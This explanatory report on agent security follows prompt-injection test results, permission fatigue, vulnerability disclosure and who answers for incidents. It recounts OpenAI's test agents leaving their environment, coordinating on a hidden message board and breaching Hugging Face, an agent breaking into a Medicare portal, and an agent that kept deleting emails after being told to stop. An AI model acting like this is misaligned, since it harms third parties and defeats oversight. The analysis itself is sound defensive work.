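Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users, and Anthropic published the results to support a change to its own product. But even if real users blocked three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss about half of them early in a session and about 85% after 50 prompts.

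Developers rate their own attention to permission requests more highly. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. About three quarters said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time.

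Many users turn off permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what would happen. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows all the code in that file to run.

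All of the evidence above comes from software work. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task. One group had to allow or deny every action, and a second decided only on actions that a model referred to them. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for reading private data, spending, sending and deleting. The table shows how often people approved the seven actions beyond the task when prompted.

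| Action beyond the task | Decided on every action | Model reviewed first | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
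| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who set their own rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later, and they said yes more often than the other groups. Even counting the actions their "never" rules stopped, they blocked about 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% in the group that decided on every action. The study was small, and Yan recruited some of the third group later without random assignment. Some of the approvals may also have been sensible, since many people would welcome a call to the airport.

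### Whether users should answer for the permissions they grant

The developers of the GitHub assistant told Eykholt and colleagues that a user who tags a report is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". This position can reasonably be defended because users choose the agent, benefit from its work, and are the only ones who know some of the relevant facts, such as whether an unfamiliar address belongs to their new accountant. The Frontier Model Forum adds that the possible damage grows with the permissions a user has granted, and that users differ in skill and in willingness to take risks. If hosts had to prevent every mistake, they might remove features that careful people use safely.

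But the person who tagged a bug report couldn't see what they were agreeing to, because the testers had hidden their instructions in a link with no visible text. A developer reading the page saw only blank space, while the assistant read the full command. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that user approval "is not a reliable security boundary". More generally, they criticise developers for relying on vague instructions to the model, or on end users who cannot fully assess the risks, to provide security.

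Instructions to the model also only weakly limit what an agent does. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

Users also have to accept the controls that the host offers. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The commercial agents often made users choose between frequent prompts and automatic review that users could barely inspect or control. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that had a permission setting, and users could not grant it in advance. Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions in ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser.

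The fairest division of responsibility depends on what the user has to decide at the prompt. The bookkeeper can reasonably be held responsible for a decision about her own wishes, such as whether the assistant may send this message to this person. She can't be held responsible for judging whether a command is safe or a server is honest, because the prompt doesn't contain the information she would need. Under MCP's specification, users should understand all data access, but a host that displays only a tool's name doesn't give them enough information to do so.

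If a host wants to rely on a user's consent, it should ask rarely and describe the effect of the action. A prompt such as "Forward 214 messages from your bank to an address you have never written to" would give the bookkeeper a real chance to refuse. Salerno and colleagues also recommend that hosts say whether an action can be undone and not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. Clear wording has limits, though, since the people in Yan's study read plain descriptions and still approved many actions they had not requested.

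Automatic review lets a classifier decide in the user's place whether an action is allowed. Claude Code's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the results from tools, so an instruction hidden in a document can't reach it directly. In an earlier test by Anthropic, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a piece of work, for example, has not necessarily agreed to have its history erased.

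Anthropic made this review the default on its main paid plans for individuals and teams in August 2026, and announced in October that most other Claude apps would follow. When the classifier allows a harmful action, the user did not decide to allow it, so the argument from consent no longer applies. The company that built and tuned the classifier has a much stronger reason to answer for the mistake. Anthropic still advises users to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is fair to ask of an engineer who deliberately started such a change, but less fair to ask of someone who doesn't know one is about to happen.

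### What a deployer can do that a user cannot

A deployer can set limits that its staff cannot override, so one careful decision protects even employees who have stopped reading permission prompts. In Claude Code, an organisation's administrators can fix the permission mode for everyone and forbid certain actions even when an employee asks for them. According to Anthropic, Garner Health used such settings to give all 550 of its employees the same mode.

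The allowlists described in the previous section work the same way, but they can become too complicated. Eykholt and colleagues examined the agent platform OpenClaw in February 2026. Its rules can apply to the whole system, one agent, one session or one tool, and it is hard to work out which rule takes priority. An administrator can therefore write a valid rule that doesn't do what they intended. OpenClaw's main session also runs outside a sandbox by default, with the same privileges as the user, so a hijacked agent could rewrite its own restrictions. Deployers should keep the rules where the agent cannot change them.

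A deployer also needs an inventory of its agents, with the servers, versions and keys each one uses. When news of postmark-mcp broke, a company with this inventory could have found every affected computer in minutes and replaced the right passwords. Without it, the company would have had to ask its staff what they had installed, and some would not have known.

Each agent should also have a named owner, because someone has to approve new permissions, read the logs and cancel the agent's keys when the job ends. Some published frameworks now make this a formal role. Arora and Hastings (2025) argue in *Securing Agentic AI Systems* that an organisation must be able to identify who is responsible for an agent's decisions, though the arrangement may differ between an employee's personal agent and one built into a company application. They compared their framework with a list of known attack methods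 but did not test it in a working organisation.

At the building firm, the bookkeeper uses the assistant, the IT contractor installed the invoice tool, and the director may not know the tool exists. The director could name the bookkeeper as the owner, but the bookkeeper would need help. The firm could pay the contractor to keep the inventory and check updates, but the director would still have to make sure this was done. For a firm this small, the email assistant's default settings will probably matter more than any rule the firm writes. Eykholt and colleagues argue that even most software developers lack the expertise to secure agents, and call for ready-made sandboxes that developers can add with a simple command.

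## What can a model provider promise while prompt injection has no complete fix?

The email assistant's developer can limit what a hijacked agent does, but only the model provider can make the model harder to hijack. A provider can promise, for example, that a named version of its model, with named safeguards, resisted a particular kind of attacker at a stated rate, though no provider can promise that hidden instructions will never work.

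### Why models confuse data with instructions

Databases have a similar weakness. In an SQL injection attack, an attacker types a database command into a web form that asks for a name, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database never runs the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that prompt injection may never have a comparable fix.

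A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. The bookkeeper's request, the tool descriptions and the text of an invoice reach it as one sequence. The host can mark the invoice as untrusted data, but the markers are tokens too. Training makes the model likely to treat the marked text as data, whereas a parameterised query prevents a database from interpreting the values it receives as commands.

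Providers can train a model on attacks so that it learns to ignore them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some also teach it an instruction hierarchy, which sets whose instructions take priority when the developer's conflict with those of untrusted users or third parties. Classifiers can separately check incoming text or outgoing actions. They can also make mistakes, and David C warns against filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

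These methods can still make a large difference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports a test in which professional testers attacked agents that use a web browser. Without added safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against the older Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5. In an earlier browser test on Opus 4.5, Anthropic's previous safeguards reduced the success rate from 8.0% to 7.6%, while its improved safeguards reduced it to 1.4%.

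Critics disagree about whether a complete fix is possible. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) calls prevention impossible in the general case, but says developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks. A reader replied that the paper behind this claim was about jailbreaks, in which users persuade a model to break its own rules, and that a different kind of model might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. It is therefore safer to claim only that current models have no complete fix.

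### What attackers have achieved in tests

Some of the most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, ran a benchmark of attacks collected in public competitions and supplied Shade, an automated attacker that improves with practice. The attacks tried to make agents steal private data, destroy files, take over systems or move money.

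| Test of Fable 5.1 | Who attacked | Attempts allowed | Success without injection classifiers | Success with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of coding, tool use and computer use | Competition entrants, whose attacks Gray Swan reused | 1 or 15 | 0.1% after 1 attempt; 1.0% within 15 | Not reported |
| Coding | Shade, older version | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
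| Coding | Shade, stronger version | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of attempts; 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Computer use through the screen | Shade | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing | Professional testers | 10 per scenario | 2.64% of attempts; 10 of 110 scenarios | 0%; 0 of 110 |

The same model can look almost immune to one attacker and badly exposed to another, and the most vulnerable task also changes with the attacker. On the benchmark, 4.1% of attacks through the screen succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding. Shade succeeded far more often at coding than through the screen. The email assistant mainly uses tools, for which the benchmark rate was 0.0%, but Anthropic reports no test of Shade against ordinary tool use.

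Anthropic calls the coding test highly permissive because Shade trained on the same 40 scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every attempt. But an attacker who wants to rob users of a popular email assistant can buy a copy and practise on it, so the test is partly realistic.

Fable 5.1's coding results also depend on Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's system sends that model any request a classifier flags as possibly seeking help with hacking. In the older Shade test, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses, and attacks succeeded in 9.77% of them. None succeeded in the 369 cases that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A safeguard against misuse therefore seems to have made prompt injection easier. But the classifier may have diverted the most aggressive attacks, and Fable 5.1 might have failed against some of those too.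 On Gray Swan's benchmark, switching models made almost no difference.

Other providers' models did worse on that benchmark. The best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed 9.2% of the time within 15 attempts, and most failed between 24% and 53% of the time. Gray Swan later started a public tracker, which it says it funds itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and that Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%.

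A good score on one benchmark doesn't rule out a weakness that another might find. In *FrontierBreach*, the security vendor PromptArmor claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, which had an attack success rate of only 2.5% on Gray Swan's tracker. PromptArmor's tests use longer business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades.

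### How a low rate grows over repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.56%, an attacker has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

This assumption failed in Shade's July results against Opus 5, because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. Shade succeeded in 0.56% of attempts, or about 45 of 8,000, so the formula predicts at least one success in 27 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic reports successes in only 13. In each of the other 27, all 200 attempts failed.

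The gap between predicted and observed success rates is even wider for an older model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, so repetition helps an attacker a great deal, but less than predicted. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts, because later attempts would be more likely to succeed.

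Attackers can also send one message to many people. Suppose an email has a 0.1% chance of hijacking each of 1,000 assistants. On average it hijacks one, and if the results are independent, there is a 63% chance that it hijacks at least one. But many of the assistants may run the same model with the same safeguards, so their results may not be independent. Most such emails might then hijack none, while an occasional one hijacks hundreds at once. A provider that supplies thousands of firms has to plan for such mass hijackings even if the average success rate of attacks is very low.

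### Who should answer for the risk that remains

One view is that the provider must be responsible for the model's weakness because only the provider can retrain the model, not the building firm or the company that sells the email assistant. The gap between the best and worst models supports this view, because a failure rate of 94% is clearly avoidable if a rival's model has a rate of 2%. The provider can also spread the cost of better training over all its customers.

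The other view is that the remaining risk is well known, so whoever gives the model access to a mailbox or bank account must contain that risk. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He advises designers to assume that an attacker could directly use any tool the model can call, and to rely mainly on limits outside the model, such as the sandboxes and separation described in the previous section. He says that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

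He also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails the building firm has no right to send mail in its name, so the assistant shouldn't be able to either while it reads the stranger's message. Taken literally, the rule would also stop the assistant from filing the invoice it had just read, so the host would need a separate component to file it.

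The Frontier Model Forum takes a position between these views, though it asks more of deployers than of developers. It says that developers have "ongoing work to do" on prompt injection, but gives deployers a list of specific controls, including narrow permissions and monitoring. The advice is technically sound, but the Forum represents companies that sell models, and it is much easier to hold a deployer to a specific control than a developer to "ongoing work".

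Chu gives a more theoretical reason not to rely on the provider alone, arguing that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another. In the postmark-mcp theft, for example, the server's own code copied the emails, so even a model immune to prompt injection would not have detected the copying.

The two views concern different parts of Hand's expected loss. The provider mostly affects how likely an attack is to succeed, and the deployer mostly affects how much damage it does. Suppose the building firm receives 100 hostile emails a year, and each successful one costs it $50,000. The expected loss is $1 million a year if 20% succeed and $5,000 if 0.1% succeed. If the firm stops the assistant from sending mail, each success might cost only $500, and the expected loss would fall to $10,000 at the 20% rate and $50 at the 0.1% rate.

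A model that resists prompt injection better protects every customer, including those who never change a setting. Tighter permissions protect only the firm that sets them, but they also work against attacks the provider hasn't seen. It would be unreasonable to blame the firm for a model that fails far more often than its competitors, or the provider for the firm's decision to let an invoice tool make payments. The firm needs to know how vulnerable the model is before it can decide which permissions are safe.

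### What providers owe on either view

Providers should test their models and publish results that customers can compare, but most don't yet do this well. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI gave the model a robustness score of 97.13% against instructions hidden in outside content. Customers can't compare that figure with Anthropic's success rates unless they also know which attacks OpenAI used and how many attempts it allowed. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic gave separate results for coding, browsing and other settings when other developers did not.

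Even one provider's figures can be hard to compare over time. Anthropic reported an attack success rate within 15 attempts of 2.0% for Opus 5 in July and 4.8% in September. Gray Swan had added attacks and scenarios between the tests, and Opus 4.8 could answer some requests in the later one. To allow a fair comparison, providers should report who carried out the attacks, how many attempts they had, which tools and safeguards were active, and which model answered.

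Tests also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic retired an earlier benchmark because its models were at or near the maximum score. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have also saturated common robustness tests, so OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses before wider deployment. This helps fix models, but customers can't compare two providers that each use a private attacker. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that many agent security problems lack standard benchmarks.

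A score of zero needs especially careful interpretation. No attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 browser scenarios with full safeguards, but if those scenarios were a random sample, up to 2.7% of similar ones could still be vulnerable (at 95% confidence). The testers had also developed their attacks against an older model. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes how a commissioned test of Claude Code found no successful attacks, but an independent researcher later succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts.

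Customers also need warnings that are specific enough to act on. A general warning that prompt injection is possible doesn't help the email assistant's developer choose a model or a setting. It could help to know that attacks through the screen work more often than attacks through tools, or that an older model answers some requests. A specific warning also makes it harder for the developer to claim it didn't know about the risk, but it shouldn't excuse the provider from fixing a weakness that its competitors have already fixed.

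Providers should give notice when an update changes a model's behaviour, because even experts can miss the change. Anthropic's newer models began to use "thinking" by default, working through a problem before answering. Anthropic says that Gray Swan missed this change and labelled some results "without thinking" when thinking was on. In July, the computer-use rate for Opus 5 "without thinking" was 0.39%. With thinking actually off, it was 3.57%, compared with 0.18% with thinking on, although the later tests also let Opus 4.8 answer some requests.

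If a specialist tester can miss a changed default, so can the developer of an email assistant. To give good notice, a provider would describe the change, repeat the main security tests and keep the old version available long enough for customers to run their own tests. The same applies when one model stands in for another. On Gray Swan's benchmark, about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs switched to Opus 4.8, so a host developer who had tested only Fable 5.1 would not have tested the model that took over in those runs.

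Providers should accept reports of successful attacks even when they can't fully fix the cause. A report can lead to new training examples, a better classifier or a warning to customers. If a provider dismissed it as a known limitation, others might not learn of the attack until it had harmed someone else. Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack its models through a bug bounty and published the results in earlier system cards, but it was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it released the model.

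A provider can also detect attacks that no single customer would recognise. The building firm sees one odd invoice, while the provider may see the same hidden sentence in data from hundreds of unrelated firms. It could then block the text and warn the affected host developers. David C adds that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can reveal one early. But a firm may not want its provider to search its correspondence. The Frontier Model Forum lists monitoring that protects privacy as an open research problem, so providers should at least tell customers what they monitor and how long they keep the data.

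### Open-weight models

The provider of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download and run a copy. The provider can't monitor those copies, add a classifier to them or recall a version that turns out to be weak. Users can also retrain a copy and weaken its defences, deliberately or by accident.

These providers can still test before release, publish the results, accept reports and offer a corrected version. Because they lose control of a model once they release it, they have a stronger reason than other providers to test it thoroughly first. Whoever runs the model has to monitor it and install updates. If the email assistant's developer rents an open-weight model from a hosting platform, their contract should specify which of them does this work. If the building firm runs its own copy, it takes on this work, probably without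 realizing it.

Open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate in Gray Swan's tracker. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a 64.7% success rate against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example. Part of the gap may come from safeguards around closed models, which testers usually reach through the provider's own service. The comparison is still useful because a firm that downloads an open-weight model doesn't get such safeguards with it. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, says in iAfrica's report that firms hosting these models themselves want to know whether the models have "reasonable alignment built in".

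Open weights have some security advantages. Outside researchers can examine the model directly, and a firm can keep confidential documents on its own computers. The provider also can't change the model or its defaults unless the firm installs a new version. These advantages mainly help organisations with the staff to use them. A small firm would usually be safer with a model that someone else monitors, unless its IT contractor can do that job.

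### When one firm supplies several parts

A company that fills several roles, as Anthropic does, can fix problems where it is easiest to do so. For instance, Anthropic tests its models inside its own product, Claude Cowork, and uses one classifier to check incoming text and another to check outgoing actions. Anthropic says an attack would have to defeat each classifier independently. Both may still miss the same attack, since an instruction that reads like ordinary business text could lead to an action that looks ordinary too.

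Combining roles also creates conflicts of interest. The zero in the browser test was for Fable 5.1 running inside Claude Cowork with Anthropic's full safeguards. The building firm's email assistant comes from another company, which may buy the same model without those safeguards. Anthropic competes with the companies that buy its models, so it has a commercial reason to keep its best protection for its own products. It does publish results for the model with and without added safeguards, so outside developers can see how much protection they might be missing.

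A firm with several roles can also shift blame from one role to another. In the STDIO dispute, Anthropic said safeguards were the host developer's job. That argument is weaker for Claude Desktop and Claude Code, where Anthropic is the host developer. It should have to answer for those products as a whole, including any gap between the model and the host. When it sells the model alone, it should list the safeguards that its own products use but the buyer does not receive. The email assistant's developer would then know what to build or buy before connecting the model to anyone's mailbox.

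## What happens when no party owns a weakness or an incident?

Suppose the building firm's IT contractor discovers that the invoice tool lets a stranger read the mailbox. Someone has to receive his report, decide whether the flaw counts as a vulnerability, fix it and warn everyone who has installed the tool. A company that sells ordinary software usually does all this for its own product. In an agent ecosystem, the cause may lie in the tool, the host application, the protocol's official code or the way they work together, so each owner can refer the contractor to another owner.

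### Where a vulnerability report goes

Model Context Protocol asks people to report flaws in its specification or official SDKs privately, on the affected project's GitHub page. The project's maintainers assess the report and fix the flaw. GitHub, one of the organisations authorised to do so, issues the CVE, the public identifier that scanners and alerts rely on. If SDK maintainers trace the cause to the specification, they raise it with the specification's maintainers.

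A person reporting a flaw first has to choose the right project, which is hard when several share the problem. The Security Interest Group exists partly to help with this. According to Model Context Protocol, it checks new security questions and passes them to the group that owns them, such as the authorisation, registry or SDK group. It also helps people who have filed a private report but can't reach the right maintainer.

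The group can pass a problem on, but its charter gives it no power to require a fix. It holds one call a month and uses a public chat server in between. Anyone can join, so it is a poor place to discuss the details of an unfixed flaw.

Some problems have no obvious group to handle them. The charter places certain token-handling flaws on the boundary between this group and the authorisation group. It also leaves open whether a change in a tool's behaviour after someone has approved the server counts as a new version, a reason to ask for approval again, or a security event. The invoice tool's description changed in this way overnight. The classification affects who has to act, since a new version is mainly the author's responsibility, a new approval is the host's, and a security event would require someone to warn users.

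MCP's process doesn't cover flaws in other people's products. If the flaw is in the invoice tool, the contractor has to find the tool's author, who may not answer. He could tell the MCP Registry, but it doesn't remove servers for flaws their authors introduced by mistake. If the flaw is in the email assistant, he has to report it to the assistant's developer, who also decides whether it counts as a flaw.

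### A repair without a warning

OpenCode is a widely used AI coding agent made by the company Anomaly. On 29 August 2026, the security company Pillar Security privately reported that a malicious MCP server could run code on a developer's Windows computer when the developer signed in to that server. *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In on Windows* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Anomaly fixed the flaw on 28 September but did not request a CVE or publish a security advisory. The release notes did not mention a security flaw.

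Many companies rely on scanners that compare their software with lists of known vulnerabilities. These scanners won't flag the affected versions of OpenCode, so a company has to learn of the problem some other way and then check its version numbers by hand.

Anomaly confirmed receipt of the report after a month but said that malicious MCP servers were "outside their threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026). Anomaly's security policy also places servers that a user has configured outside its trust boundary. This position is defensible, since the user chose the server and every trust model needs a limit. MCP's policy makes a similar assumption about local servers.

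The argument is weaker for a remote server. A local server already runs on the developer's computer, but a developer who signs in to a remote one has agreed only to exchange data with it. An attacker may also take over a legitimate server after the developer has added it. Anomaly had published advisories for other flaws in OpenCode that let attackers run code, including one it fixed in August.

Makers of other MCP clients had treated nearly the same flaw as a vulnerability. The one in mcp-remote received a CVE in July 2025. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58062* (2025) records another in openmcp-client, with a severity of 7.3 out of 10. Pillar proposed a severity of 9.8 for the flaw in OpenCode. That may be too high, because the attack works only if the developer starts a sign-in, but users would want to know about even a flaw rated 7.3.

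Anomaly's trust model was at most a reason not to fix the flaw. Once it had fixed the flaw, Anomaly could have published a short notice with little effort, and could have described the change there as optional. Pillar asked it to reconsider and request a CVE, without success. Someone who finds a flaw can request a CVE from another authority, but the maker knows the product best and is best placed to warn its customers.

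There is a similar dispute over Anthropic's coding agent. According to a reply to Immersive Labs' report, quoted in its *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability*, a malicious change to a project the user has already trusted "is outside the threat model of the trust prompt". On this view, a user who trusts a project once also accepts whatever its contributors add later. It is hard to see how a user could judge those additions in advance.

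### How long a weakness stays open

Anomaly repaired OpenCode 30 days after Pillar's report, but by then the risk had been public for about three years. The weakness came from a package called open, which OpenCode used to launch the browser. Someone reported the risk to the package's maintainers in 2023, and they fixed it in version 11, but OpenCode stayed on an older release. Users who still run an old version of OpenCode remain exposed.

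A single pattern can also need separate repairs in many projects. In the STDIO dispute, Anthropic and LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, both told OX Security that the behaviour was expected. According to ITPro, OX then had to report the problem to the affected projects one by one. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists a fixed version of LiteLLM, but it also lists an unnamed product with no CVE number or fixed version.

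These cases don't show how long a typical tool server stays vulnerable. That is hard to measure, because a study based on the list of CVEs would leave out OpenCode and every other product whose maker repaired a flaw quietly. Any study would also need to record when users installed the repair, which may be long after the maker published it.

Delays matter more as attackers become faster. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between a vulnerability's detection and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. This is a politician's figure without a stated method. But even if the true time were 20 times as long, it would be little more than a week, whereas OpenCode's repair took a month.

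### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, and they were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI had not intended them to leave the test environment, which it controlled. It had left out safeguards that it uses in its commercial products because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

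OpenAI's technical report describes several earlier warnings:

- In late May, agents reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team noticed unauthorised internet access and an agent using an improvised message board.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test, but those on call advised that it was not necessary to stop the run.
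- On 5 July, after a shared software service had crashed, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July.

By 8 July the agents were back on the internet. OpenAI had the information it needed, because the staff who investigated the June alert had seen the message board. But the leaders responsible for incident response had not known about the board or understood its importance.

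Only OpenAI could have changed the test itself. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI considers the unsolved tasks a significant reason why the agents began to probe their surroundings.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. The alert on 27 June also did not stop the run. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That may help more than better detection, because teams would pause when in doubt instead of carrying on.

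Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. It published a notice on 16 July and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered that the agents were its own only on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service.

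The tests had continued in the meantime. On 19 July agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which set off the alert that led to the discovery. If Hugging Face had known whom to call on 13 July, OpenAI might have stopped the tests six days earlier. Labels that identify an agent's owner would probably not have helped, because these agents used other people's credentials and sent some of their traffic through outside services.

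Others could have made the intrusion harder. Users of Hugging Face had left credentials where anyone could find them, and the agents collected 14 from a single public dataset. Hugging Face's own systems had flaws, and so did the software service that JFrog had developed and OpenAI ran. But none of them had started the test or could see what the agents were doing inside OpenAI.

Outside researchers examined only part of what happened. Two staff members of the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, and METR (2026) says their investigation focused mostly on 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that OpenAI had defined this period as the scope of the incident. The period excludes the decision on 27 June to let the run continue, so the public depends largely on OpenAI's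 own account of it.

A commenter on the post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* called for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a transport accident, and suggested that the law could require this for incidents above a certain severity. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the earlier warnings itself. But a company that chooses what outsiders examine can keep them away from its own staff's mistakes, whether or not it intends to.

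### The Medicare portal

In the other case, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending in Australia failed to get non-public data from one government institute. On 19 June 2026 Australian time (18 June UTC), it then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance system. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), the agent copied unpublished statistics and internal files, but the government believes it did not reach personal data.

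Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what happened next, using emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past agent activity. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia at an address the public uses to report security flaws. The agency's staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

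OpenAI took about 54 days to notice the break-in and another 29 to email the agency. The portal's flaw remained open during those 29 days, and somebody else could have used it. OpenAI had been much quicker in July, when it told JFrog about a flaw in the software service one day after staff discovered the damage. OpenAI relied on that service itself, which gave it a reason to want a fast repair that it didn't have with the portal.

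OpenAI's choice of address also caused delay. An inbox for security flaws suits a researcher who has found a weakness in a website. OpenAI was reporting something more serious, because its own agent had already used the weakness and taken files. OpenAI explained this in its email, but the email arrived among tips that the agency checked once a day. Copying in Australia's cyber security centre might have saved several days. OpenAI also had a chance to raise the matter when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister earlier in September, though Altman may not have known about the incident then.

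The table sets out both cases in the same way.

| Question | Hugging Face | Services Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the agents' environment? | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who could have stopped the break-in? | OpenAI, by ending the test after an earlier warning; Hugging Face, by closing flaws in its systems | OpenAI, by limiting what the agent could do; Services Australia, by securing its portal |
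| Who noticed first? | Hugging Face | OpenAI, about eight weeks later |
| Who told whom? | Hugging Face told the public and law enforcement by 16 July; OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September; senior officials learned nine days later |
| Who accepted fault? | OpenAI said that some early signals could have led to an earlier response | OpenAI apologised and told parliament that its response was not good enough |
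| What changed? | OpenAI stopped using the main model involved and set new rules for pausing tests | OpenAI introduced live monitoring; the government accepted 18 recommendations, including compulsory reporting |

SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised on 29 September. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that an alarm now sounds if a model uses the internet in an unexpected way during a test. Kwon said the alarm had allowed OpenAI to tell the New South Wales government within 48 hours about another unauthorised access. If that is right, OpenAI can report such incidents within days when it monitors its tests, and the 83 days were largely avoidable.

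Other developers can search their records too. A manager at Anthropic told the same committee that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation logs after the Hugging Face incident and found no similar cases on Australian websites. The review was limited to records Anthropic keeps and cases it knew how to look for. But the Medicare case was discovered through old records, so such searches can uncover incidents that victims haven't noticed.

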